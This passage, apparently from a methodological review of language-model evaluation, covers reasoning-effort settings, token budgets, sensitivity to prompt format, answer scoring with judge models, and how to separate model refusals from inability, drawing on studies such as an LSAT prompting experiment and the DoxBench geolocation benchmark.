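For each score, an evaluator should record the exact model version, the company that served it, whether reasoning was switched on, the effort level and every token limit. Setting the effort level explicitly is safer than relying on a default. For OpenAI's newer models, the evaluator should also record whether the model ran in "pro" mode, which does more work at the same effort level. Two models set to "high" may do very different amounts of reasoning, and only the token counts show the difference, so evaluators should report how many reasoning tokens the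 model used. OpenAI and Google return this number with each response. Evaluators should also report how many responses ran out of tokens before the reply.

### The LSAT experiment

The most detailed test of prompts on reasoning models so far uses the LSAT, a multiple-choice admission test for American law schools. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten older tests, using three prompts. The minimal prompt asked for the answer. The structured prompt told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score, identify premises and conclusions, and explain why each wrong option fails. The letter-only prompt told the model to respond with only the letter.

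Ku first tested for differences between the prompts and found no significant one for any model. Because a small test can miss a real difference, Ku also tested for equivalence, meaning whether the data rule out a gap of 2 points or more. Ku made nine such comparisons per model, comparing three pairs of prompts on the whole set and on each of its two sections, logical reasoning and reading comprehension.

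| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Equivalent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |
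| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |

The six larger models, which Ku calls frontier models, passed 43 of 54 equivalence tests. For these models, the letter-only result is good evidence that the instruction left the hidden reasoning in place. Ku's broader conclusion, that prompt design can neither improve nor degrade the performance of reasoning models on the LSAT, is weaker than it looks.

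GPT-5 got only 12 of the 1,037 questions wrong with the minimal prompt. Another prompt could have raised its score by at most 1.2 points, so only a harmful prompt could have changed the score by more than the test's 2-point margin. That margin is generous even for harm, because a 2-point drop would have meant about 33 wrong answers instead of 12. A harder exam, on which the same models scored 50%, might show effects that can't appear on the LSAT when scores are this high.

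The two small models' scores had plenty of room to move, but their answers are too unstable for the results to be conclusive. When Ku shuffled the order of the answer options, the 7-billion-parameter model switched between right and wrong on 308 questions, about 30% of the set, while its overall score moved by less than a point. If a new prompt causes as many switches, the uncertainty in the difference between two prompts is about 3 points either way. The model would then fail a 2-point equivalence test even if its two scores were identical. So the prompts may have had no effect on the small models, or an effect of a few points.

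Ku also ran the three prompts on the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, which became public after the training data of all eight models ended. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt. This difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set. The newer test is more useful as a check on memorisation. The older questions may have been in the training data, and a model that remembers an answer would gain little from a better prompt. But the frontier models scored about as well on the new questions as on the old ones, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

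### Scores with reasoning switched off

Ku could switch reasoning off in only two of the eight models. On the 77 recent questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 98.7% to 90.9% and GPT-5 from 98.7% to 93.5%. The often-quoted loss of "up to 8 points" is the Claude figure, and it amounts to six questions. The 1,037 older questions give better estimates because there are more of them. On these, Claude Opus 4 lost 2.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.4, which nearly quadrupled GPT-5's wrong answers, from 12 to 47. Claude Opus 4 lost 3.9 points in logical reasoning and only 0.2 in reading comprehension, much like the pattern Sprague and colleagues found for written reasoning in older models.

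The size of the loss is uncertain because it is unclear what setting GPT-5 actually ran with. Ku reports using the effort level "none", but according to *ReasoningEffort type*, a page in Microsoft's developer documentation, models before GPT-5.1 do not support that level. This problem does not affect the Claude result.

The other detail, the choice of prompt, affects both models. The scores with reasoning on match those for the minimal prompt, so Ku probably used that prompt with reasoning off as well. Because the minimal prompt lets a model write out its working in the visible reply, turning reasoning off may have moved some of the reasoning there from the hidden part of the output. If so, answering directly could lower scores by more than these results show. A proper direct-answer test would turn reasoning off, use the letter-only prompt, and count how many replies were long.

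Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen4-Max, even with its reasoning mode off, gave long responses to most mathematics questions when asked to answer directly. A judge model found reasoning in all 80 of the long responses it read. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, the model scored 8.0 points higher when asked to reason step by step than when asked to answer directly, and 16.2 points higher than when the researchers forced its answers to be short. Google Cloud similarly warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies may contain "reasoning-style text" even with a thinking budget of zero.

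The method used to get direct answers also affects comparisons between models. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models with a reasoning switch, seven of them from the Qwen family, on grade-school mathematics. In 11 of the 28 possible pairs, which model gained more from reasoning depended on whether they had requested or forced the direct answers.

### How scores rise with the budget

Safety evaluators want to know what a model could do for someone willing to pay for more computation, so they need scores at several computing budgets. The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Most of them are of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

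Agents have two token budgets, which are easy to confuse. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, and between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, counting everything the model read and wrote. Only the 16,000-token limit is a thinking budget in the sense used so far.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models far larger total token budgets than cyber evaluations usually allow. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens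 than older models.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At a steady rate, the model would succeed 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 20%, tests with 2 million or 10 million tokens would not show that the model could reach that threshold. An attacker would not need to be wealthy to use the larger budget, since an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60.

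Similar gains appear in some areas outside cybersecurity. AISI found that raising the total budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, improved by about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that gains varied widely across seven benchmarks, with extra tokens adding little on some. Newer models usually pulled ahead of older ones at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress between generations. The researchers recommend reporting a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score depends on the evaluator's token limit as well as the model's ability.

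None of these curves isolates the effect of longer thinking, because a larger total also allows more tool use and repeated attempts. Gains from longer thinking alone seem to level off sooner. McFadyen and colleagues chose 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because earlier work reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there. Anthropic likewise states that most of Claude Fable 5.2's gain in capability is already present at high effort, with uneven gains above it, and suggests "max" for measuring the model's ceiling. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should therefore test at "max", even if the gain is usually small and the run expensive.

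### Open models under three prompting strategies

Prompts can affect reasoning models more than the LSAT results might suggest. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found large differences in scores between prompts. They tested seven open models with zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought prompts on science questions (ARC-Challenge), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the easier levels of MATH, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table shows the two strongest models' scores, each based on 238 questions (500 for TruthfulQA).

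| Test | Model | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Few-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-4-E4B | 89.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 79.4% | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-4-E4B | 79.0% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 69.3% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | Gemma-4-E4B | 63.0% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
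| TruthfulQA | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 60.2% | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-4-E4B | 60.4% | 42.2% | 69.0% |

The chain-of-thought prompts for the two multiple-choice tests encouraged reasoning but still told the model to output only the answer. Manik and Wang reran 500 ARC-Challenge questions on four models with a prompt that allowed up to four short steps and asked for the letter on a marked last line. Average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. Some of the gain came from answer extraction. With a different extractor, the scores were 72.9% and 92.0%, a gap of 19 points instead of 31.

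Short output limits probably explain much of the disagreement with Ku. Manik and Wang allowed 256 tokens for multiple-choice questions, 512 for GSM8K and 1,024 for MATH. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.8% and 4.2% on GSM8K, and the extractor found no answer in at least 95.8% of its outputs. Those outputs averaged about 2,000 characters, roughly what 512 tokens hold, so the limit probably cut most of them off. With a more lenient extractor, which searched the whole response for a likely answer, the model scored between 44.5% and 50.8%. The two Qwen models scored between 5.8% and 20.2% on TruthfulQA, below the 23.8% that always choosing the first option would score.

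Manik and Wang reasonably treat such failures as a problem for anyone who wants to use the model with this software, but the scores are nearly useless as estimates of mathematical ability or truthfulness. They also cannot show which prompt suits a reasoning model best, because a prompt that happens to shorten the reasoning will score best under a tight limit.

### Worked examples

Few-shot prompts gave ordinary language models some of their largest early gains, but the evidence for reasoning models is limited and mixed. In Manik and Wang's tests, Qwen3-8B achieved the highest GSM8K score of any model, 81.9%, with a few-shot prompt, but that prompt lowered Gemma-4-26B-A4B's score on the same test by 11 points compared with the zero-shot prompt. On ARC-Challenge, when the prompt allowed short reasoning and prescribed the last line, adding examples lowered average accuracy from 89.3% to 82.3%.

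*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) suggests that examples mainly show the model what form its answer should take, which would explain some of these results. Its evidence comes from strong language models in general. Eight examples, chosen by several retrieval methods, usually did no better than a zero-shot prompt and sometimes did worse. Changing the number of examples rarely helped, apart from slight gains on GSM8K. If the explanation is right, an evaluator can often get the same benefit by describing the form clearly, without the risk that examples with short answers will discourage reasoning, as they did in Ariel and colleagues' experiments.

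### What to vary in a reasoning model

Telling a model to think step by step now has little effect if the model already reasons by default. Ku's structured prompt never raised a frontier model's score by more than 0.1 points on the larger set, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in logical reasoning. An evaluator who has time for only a few runs should use them to test different effort levels and token limits. Worked examples are worth trying when the answer has an unusual form.

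The required answer format and a clear description of the task still matter, for the same reasons as in older models. For Qwen models whose reasoning is turned on or off in the prompt, evaluators also still need to check the template.

Evaluators can replace the old comparison between direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts by running one fixed prompt at the lowest and highest effort levels, with an output limit that almost no response reaches. If the model's reasoning can be turned off, a third run without it, using a strict answer-only prompt, comes closest to a direct answer. If it can't, as with Claude Fable 5.2, evaluators should label the score from the lowest effort level as a low-effort score, because the model may still have reasoned at length on the hardest questions.

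## Wording, layout and the scoring of answers

Every prompt template contains small formatting choices that do not change the task, such as whether a colon follows the word "Question" or which character separates one solved example from the next. In several studies, these choices have changed scores by tens of points. Some researchers think the models themselves are too sensitive to formatting, while others think much of the change comes from scoring methods that miss correct answers.

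### Searching through equivalent formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how prompt layout affected models from 2022 and 2023. Those models are now outdated, but later studies still measure sensitivity in much the same way.

The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for generating prompt formats, to define which layouts mean the same thing. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields with spaces, line breaks or symbols, and label the options in a list, for example with letters or Roman numerals in round or square brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they use the same rules and the same descriptors. Changing "Passage" to "PASSAGE" therefore gives an equivalent format, but changing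 it to "Text" does not, because a synonym might change the meaning.

The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Measuring it exactly for 320 formats and 2,500 questions takes 800,000 model answers. The researchers' search method, FormatSpread, estimated the spread to within 2 points using 5% of those answers.

FormatSpread keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy, which narrows as results come in. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, so promising formats soon get most of the tests. It uses half of the tests to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst, by choosing the lowest draw instead. This technique, called Thompson sampling, came within 1 point of the true spread with 51,200 answers, while dividing the same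 number of answers equally among the formats came within 4 points.

Accuracy does not change smoothly between formats that differ only slightly. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would give. A simpler search that started from one format and kept any small change that helped would therefore not work well here.

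Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

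In one task, a model had to sort short passages by four kinds of stereotype. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The score with colons was far below chance, so the model must have favoured wrong labels under that format.

Format performance correlated only weakly between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. The researchers recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats.

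### Whole layouts and single characters

A larger change of layout can also favour one model over another. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), and JSON and YAML (two notations for structured data). On MMLU, the test of academic subjects, GPT-3.5 did best with JSON, scoring 59.7% against 50.0% with Markdown. A preview version of GPT-4 did best with Markdown, scoring 81.2% against 73.9% with JSON. GPT-4 therefore led by 14 points when both models got JSON and by 31 when both got Markdown.

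These results suggest that scoring may matter too. He and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16% of the MMLU questions in Markdown and JSON. But a model that gets 50.0% right in one format and 59.7% in the other would give the same correct answer in both on about 30% of questions, even if its successes in the two formats were unrelated. So low a figure is hard to explain unless the comparison counted different ways of writing the same answer as different answers.

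In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller change, varying only the character that separated one example from the next. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The table gives the spread in scores, in percentage points, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

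| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

Some of the largest spreads come from one or two unusual separators. GPT-4o scored 33.0% on MMLU with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with each of the other 28 characters. Gemma scored 65.0% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark and at least 79.0% with every other character. Because the spread depends only on the two most extreme scores, it tends to grow with the number of formats an evaluator tries, and it is a poor measure of how much a typical choice of format would lower the score.

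In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, when the three smaller models all get the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five, including the ordinary line break. Llama-3.1-8B can lead only if its rivals get a different and worse separator. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that changing this one character can put any model in the lead.

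One recommendation is to add a line that tells the model which character separates the examples. This raised Qwen's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. But scores still varied with the choice of separator. With the added line, the spread for Llama-3.1-8B was still 17.5 points on MMLU, and on CommonsenseQA it grew from 29 points to 46. The other recommendation, to use a line break or an exclamation mark as the separator, is easier to follow and gave good results for all three model families.

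### The case that scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the results in two ways.

The rigid method depended on the benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, software compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, without reading any reply. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counted the words the reply shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years". For MATH, the set of competition problems, it extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the reference.

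The alternative was to let the model write a reply and have another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it matched the reference answer. The judge also received the question.

Scoring by option probabilities can record a different answer from the one the model would write. Suppose the correct answer is B and a model is about to write "The correct option is B". At the first position of its reply, it might give 92% of the probability to "The", 4% to "A", 3% to "B" and the rest to "C" and "D". The method compares only the letters, so it records A and marks the model wrong. If the prompt ended with "Answer:", the model might start with "B", and the same method would mark it right, even though the model's written answer would be B in both cases.

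On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates with option probabilities, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points. Twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5, so the true figure is probably 1.7.)

To see whether templates change the ranking of models, Hua and colleagues calculated the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template. They also had people mark one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, and counted how often all 12 templates led to the same mark.

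| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The MATH row is the best evidence that the quality of the scoring matters more than using a judge, because a careful rule did just as well there. Hua and colleagues also rescored two older models to test whether newer ones had become more robust. Llama-2-7B, from the same family Sclar and colleagues tested, averaged 37.1% with a standard deviation of 14.1 points under rigid scoring, and 55.9% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points under the judge. Much of the large sensitivity in the older results may therefore also come from the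 scoring.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

In the multiple-choice tests, switching to a judge replaced the scoring method and also let the model write a reply, possibly with some reasoning in it. Part of the improvement may come from being able to write a reply, since Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason without being asked. For these benchmarks, "extraction failed on correct answers" is a loose description, because there was no written answer to extract before the judge was introduced.

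Prompt format still matters considerably when the judge scores the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the same four open models still changed places often, with a rank correlation of 0.50. In the sample that people marked, Gemma-2-9B was right under some templates and wrong under others on nearly half the questions. Its average score hides much of this because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The pattern makes sense if a small wording change matters mainly when the model is close to undecided, which happens more often on hard questions.

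Results from models that accept images and video also suggest that scoring doesn't explain all the differences between prompts. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, gave ten such models up to 61 prompts and found differences in accuracy of up to 15%. They checked their answer extractor by hand, and on one benchmark it picked the answer a person would have picked for 99.7% of one model's outputs and 99.3% of GPT-4o's, so extraction errors can't account for a 15% difference there. But some of the prompts change more than the wording. One tells the model to act as a careless student, and another suggests that option A has a 25% chance of being right. The study is therefore good evidence that instructions affect answers, but weaker evidence about changes that preserve the meaning.

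Nobody has yet rescored the separator results with a judge. Su and colleagues seem to have scored the open models by option probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues found least reliable. For GPT-4o, they had to extract a letter from the text, and they wrote their own extractor after the standard one failed to parse the replies. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a public set of instructions, and its MMLU score then varied by only 1.2 points across the 30 separators. Its worst score, 57.0%, was higher than the 8B model's best, 52.0%. The 8B model probably has at least as much knowledge, so its low scores are more likely due to how its answers were scored than to a lack of knowledge.

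Some of the separator effect seems to arise inside the model. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a key in a list of examples, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues found that a line break raised the attention score of the correct key by 25% compared with a space. Attention is how a model weighs earlier parts of its input. Without a clear boundary between examples, the model may well give too much weight to the wrong part.

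The balance of evidence favours Hua and colleagues on the very large effects. An evaluator who sees a swing of 50 points or more on easy multiple-choice questions should suspect the scoring first. Smaller effects, of a few points on average and more on hard questions, remain under good scoring and can change the order of closely matched models. Sclar and colleagues' own data fit this interpretation. In their tests, 24% of single small changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when they checked whether the output began with the expected answer, but only 11% did when they ranked the valid options by probability.

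A judge also makes errors. Hua and colleagues compared the judge's marks with the majority vote of three people using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.98 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and SimpleQA, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The people also agreed least with one another on NarrativeQA, so kappa was low there partly because the answers are hard to mark.

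The judge can also create the sensitivity it is supposed to remove. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers, but 2.0 points when Gemini judged them itself. The two judges gave very similar results for the other six models.

### Requiring JSON, a set sentence or a bare letter

Evaluators often prescribe an answer format to make answers easier to extract. The main risk is that the format leaves the model no room to reason before answering. For example, a prompt that requires a JSON record is in effect a direct-answer prompt unless the record has a reasoning field before the answer field.

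Some software enforces the required answer format by blocking every token that would break it and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. In the invented example above, blocking everything except the four letters would make "A" the most probable output, even though the model would otherwise have written a sentence ending in B. Enforcement therefore guarantees that a program can read the answer, but it can change which answer the model gives. Without enforcement, a scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because of a missing bracket.

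The strongest evidence for a loss of accuracy comes from Manik and Wang, who saw a large gain on school science questions when their prompt allowed a few short reasoning steps before the answer letter. That prompt changed the answer format but also gave the model more room to reason, and the reasoning probably accounts for much of the gain.

Ku's results on the law school admission test point the other way, since the letter-only prompt did not hurt the frontier reasoning models. Prescribing the wording of the reply also seems to do little harm to accuracy on easy questions. Five of Hua and colleagues' 12 multiple-choice templates do this, for example by asking for "The answer is" followed by the choice. On ARC-Challenge, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most about 1 point across the 12 templates. If the prescribed sentences had lowered accuracy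 by more than about 2 points on average, the standard deviation would have been larger.

He et al. varied the layout of the prompt but kept the output instructions the same, so their JSON results don't show whether asking for a reply in JSON lowers accuracy. Any drop in accuracy probably depends on the task and on how much reasoning the model can do before it has to fill in the JSON. An evaluator can measure the drop by running the questions twice, once with the reply in JSON and once with a free-form reply that a second request converts to JSON.

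### Why equivalent prompts give different probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. Inside a model, each layer turns the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model computes the next token from the last of these vectors. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let y be the correct answer. The gradient g describes how fast the log probability of y changes as each number in h₀ changes. For a small step from h₀ to h₁, the change in log probability is roughly the gradient multiplied by the step:

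log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

A product of two vectors like this one can't be larger than the product of their lengths, which gives the bound:

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

For instance, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the two prompts are 5 units apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5, so the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.65. Equivalent prompts would get nearly equal probabilities if the model placed them close together or had a very small gradient.

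Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers, while the language models moved equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the bound from rising. Typing errors generally moved the vectors further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least.

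The account is better at explaining why sensitivity is possible than at predicting how large it will be, because a high bound allows a large change but does not cause one. The formula also omits terms that matter when the step is long, so at a distance of 70 the bound is approximate and the true change could exceed it.

Liu and Chu also ran one prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, making the replacement three quarters of the way through the model reduced the average difference in log probability between the two prompts from 2.49 (a factor of about 12 in probability) to 0.73 (a factor of about 2). This shows that much of the difference passes through those vectors. The experiment is not a strong test of the formula, because making two computations identical partway through would bring their results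 closer under almost any theory.

They also found that in nine of the 11 models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the raw score of the correct answer than the choice of question did. This matters to the dispute over scoring because option-probability scoring uses these raw scores directly. A template that raises or lowers the scores of all the options equally doesn't affect the result, since their order stays the same, but one that favours a particular letter can change it.

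Changing a prompt can also alter a model's internal computation without changing its answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked the words of a question in every possible combination to calculate how much each group of words adds to the model's score for the right answer. One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the template's "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the contribution of the pair "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from dogs to chickens. In the models the researchers examined in detail, most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same.

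They found less of this instability in larger models and in prompts with solved examples, and for most models a single example brought most of the improvement. Su and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from moving from the 8B to the 70B Llama model. Both results can hold because the first study measures internal effects under small template changes, while Su and colleagues measure accuracy under different separators. The accuracy result matters more to an evaluator who needs a score.

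### Factual questions and opinion questions

Prompt format matters even more when researchers study the political views or values a model expresses. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of opinion questions, including items from the World Values Survey, an international poll. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with seven kinds of prompt change, at a temperature of zero. For each question, they calculated consistency, the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer.

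| Kind of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. The very low figures for option order may be misleading, because Kamal and colleagues do not clearly say that they traced each letter back to its option after shuffling. If they did not, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent because its letter kept changing. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so opinions are still less stable, by about 5 points instead of 6.

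The difference probably arises because a model that knows the right answer tends to keep giving it when the wording changes, while many opinion questions have several answers that the model finds about equally probable, so layout and labels have more influence. A single reply to a political questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of a stable view, and a study that reports one should also report how often the reply stays the same when the layout changes. However, consistency does not establish accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a factual question.

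### Checking whether a difference is real

When two formats give different scores, the evaluator should first read some of the outputs, especially those marked wrong under the worse format. Correct answers in an unexpected form are usually easy to spot. If a reader checks n randomly chosen outputs and finds no scoring mistakes, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of 100 with no mistakes therefore makes an error rate much above 3% unlikely, so scoring mistakes probably don't explain a 20-point gap, but they could explain a 2-point gap.

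For each format, evaluators should also count the outputs in which the extractor found no answer, and separate refusals from answers it failed to read. This count gives an upper bound on how far extraction failures could have lowered the score. Suppose format A scores 70% with 2% of outputs unparsed, and format B scores 58% with 15% unparsed. If the parsed answers were marked correctly, the true score is between 70% and 72% for A and between 58% and 73% for B, so A's 12-point lead could disappear.

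Evaluators can also score the same outputs with a second method, such as a judge model alongside an extraction rule. If they have saved the full text, they don't need new answers from the tested model. A person can then settle the cases where the two methods disagree. A judge model may make more mistakes on some formats than on others, so evaluators should compare its scores with human marks on answers from every format before relying on it.

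When answers are scored by option probabilities, the model produces no text for the evaluator to read. The evaluator can have the model write replies to a few hundred of the questions and count how often the written answer matches the option with the highest probability. If they rarely match under one format but often match under another, the difference in scores may have little to do with what the model knows.

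## Telling refusal apart from inability

If a scorer marks refusals as wrong answers, a model that won't do a task gets the same score as one that can't. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models and 268 people without special training could work out where photographs were taken. GPT-4o located 6.03% of the photographs precisely, and the people located 6.01%. The people gave a usable answer 99% of the time but were nearly always wrong. GPT-4o gave one for only about an eighth of the photographs, but almost half of those were right.

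### Bounds on the missing answers

Let r be the refusal rate and s the accuracy on the questions the model answers. If refusals earn no marks, the overall accuracy A is

A = (1 − r) × s

An evaluator who knows A and r can divide to get s. Neither A nor s says how the model would have scored if it had answered everything, but there are limits. Suppose the answers it already gave stay the same. If all the missing answers would have been wrong, the score stays at A, and if all would have been right, it rises by r:

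A ≤ accuracy with every question answered ≤ A + r

The range is as wide as the refusal rate, so a 5% refusal rate leaves 5 percentage points of uncertainty, while a 60% rate leaves the model's ability largely unknown. On four-option questions, a realistic lower limit is about A + r/4, because blind guessing would get about a quarter of the refused questions right. Two models are sure to keep their order only if their ranges don't overlap.

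### Locating photographs

Luo and colleagues built DoxBench, a set of 500 photographs they took with iPhones in six parts of California. They staged many to look like the selfies and casual pictures people post online. The plain prompt asked "Where is it?" and required an address in a fixed form. An answer counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right spot, the distance at which Californian privacy law treats a location as sensitive.

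Their *verifiable response rate* is the share of photographs for which a model returned a specific address in the required form. A reply in the wrong form counts as missing, so the missing share can include formatting failures as well as refusals. The bounds still hold if r stands for the whole missing share. The table's last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Who answered | Usable answers | Precise, all photographs | Precise, usable answers only | Range if all answered |
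|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.10% | 6.01% | 6.1% | 6.0–6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.95% | 6.03% | 46.6% | 6.0–93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 23.35% | 4.85% | 20.8% | 4.9–81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 9.47% | 3.30% | 34.8% | 3.3–93.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.77% | 7.49% | 8.4% | 7.5–18.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.41% | 17.40% | 22.2% | 17.4–39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.53% | 19.73% | 23.3% | 19.7–35.2% |

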